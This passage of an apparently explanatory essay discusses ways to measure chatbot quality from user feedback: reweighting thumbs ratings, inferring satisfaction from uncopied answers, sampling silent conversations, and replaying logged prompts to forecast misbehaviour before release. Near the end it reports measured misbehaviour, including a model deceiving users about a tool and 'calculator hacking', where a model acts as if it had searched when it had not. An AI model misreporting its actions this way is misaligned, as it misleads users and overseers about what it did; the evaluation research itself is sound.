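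Morandi and Viswanathan instead weight each topic by its share of conversations. Suppose programming makes up 20% of conversations but 60% of ratings, and that 50% of the programming ratings and 90% of the others are positive. The plain average is 66% positive, and the weighted average is 82%.

This works only if, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to leave a rating. Half the ratings on a topic could be positive because half the users are satisfied, or because 80% are satisfied but dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate. The ratings alone don't show which is true.

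The researchers therefore gave their statistical model rough expectations of how often each kind of user responds. In their simulation, the model's estimates were 4 to 13 points from the true quality, much closer than the plain average. Without those expectations, the estimates were off by 22 to 33 points. The researchers argue that a company can get the expectations from its own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. But those counts also depend on how many answers were bad, which is what the company is trying to find out.

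### Interpreting silence

A related method, from *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, deals with answers that users didn't copy. It estimates y, the chance that a user likes an answer, and t, the chance that the user is inclined to copy at all. If the user doesn't copy the answer, the chance that the user liked it is

y(1 − t)/(1 − yt)

Suppose y is 0.8. For casual conversation, where t might be 0.2, the chance is still 0.76 if the user doesn't copy the reply. For a factual question with a t of 0.9, it falls to 0.29. The method therefore lowers its estimate sharply when a user doesn't copy a factual answer, but only slightly when a user doesn't copy a chat reply.

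The researchers tested this on public ratings, hiding many of them to imitate users who don't leave ratings. On one dataset, a reward model that treated missing ratings as dislike explained 15% of the variation in the true ratings. Their method explained 52%, compared with 48% for the best existing alternative. It also helped in later training, raising one model's score on a safety test from 0.84 to 0.93.

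The method has the same weakness as the correction for thumbs. If users copy 40% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 80% of those answers and copy half of the ones they like, or like 50% and copy 80% of the ones they like. The paper proves that its training objective is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the method has estimated both rates correctly. Real logs don't include users' hidden ratings to check those estimates against.

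### Reviewing silent conversations

Reviewers could make that check by judging a random sample of silent conversations. In the invented example of a hundred requests, the chatbot failed 32 of the 92 people who didn't complain, or 35%. With that failure rate, a sample of 200 conversations, which is small for a large company, would typically give an estimate that is off by about three percentage points.

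Judging the conversations correctly is difficult. Potts and Sudhof each read 100 WildChat conversations and found that reviewing just one thoroughly could take extensive research, so they used two AI models to label failures. The models agreed on 86% of conversations when they read the transcripts, and on 94% when they instead received a list of events that AI models had tagged. Models working from the same list are likely to agree more often, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the labels are right.

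Reviewing only suspicious conversations would save time, but they are hard to find. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from users' messages, using labels supplied by the users. Their measure is roughly the share of flagged messages whose users really were dissatisfied, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Random flagging would score 17.8%, and the best models scored up to 15 points more. On average, about two thirds of the best models' flags would therefore be false alarms.

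Comparing a message with the user's previous one seemed to help. This makes sense because a sudden switch to curt messages may be more informative than consistent curtness. Flagged conversations help developers find examples of failures, but measuring how common failures are still requires a random sample.

### Writing a second answer

To separate the quality of an answer from the user's mood, a developer can take a logged prompt, have a model write two answers and ask a rater to compare them. The user does no extra work, but the rater may have to read a private conversation.

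Existing training methods do only part of this. Jin and colleagues used rewrites that answer the same prompt as the originals, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' method involves no second answer. Neither study tested whether its method reduces the effect of mood. Researchers could test this by training one reward model on users' reactions to single answers and another on paired answers to the same prompts, then checking how accurately each model ranks answers after a calm prompt and after an angry one.

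### Replaying old prompts

Of the six measures, replay has been tested most extensively on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer OpenAI model write the next answer. Another model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool, and the researchers compared the rates with those after release.

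When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction 84% of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts, replay was right 92% of the time and those tests 54%. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did not beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many barely changed.

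The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from technical differences between the replay system and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

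That remaining error includes any effect of users adapting to GPT-5.4, as well as changes in their tasks and in who used ChatGPT. It suggests that a few months of changing prompts had a modest effect on these rates. But the models were closely related, and the study did not measure how helpful the answers were.

OpenAI used conversations only from people who allowed it to train on their data, and removed identifying details automatically. It excluded temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files, so a translator who uploaded her spreadsheet would be left out. Outside researchers can replay WildChat conversations instead, but predictions based on them were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data.

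Replay usually stops after one new answer, so it doesn't show how a user would respond to that answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early tests with several simulated turns. A developer can learn how people change their prompts for a new model only by letting some of them use it.
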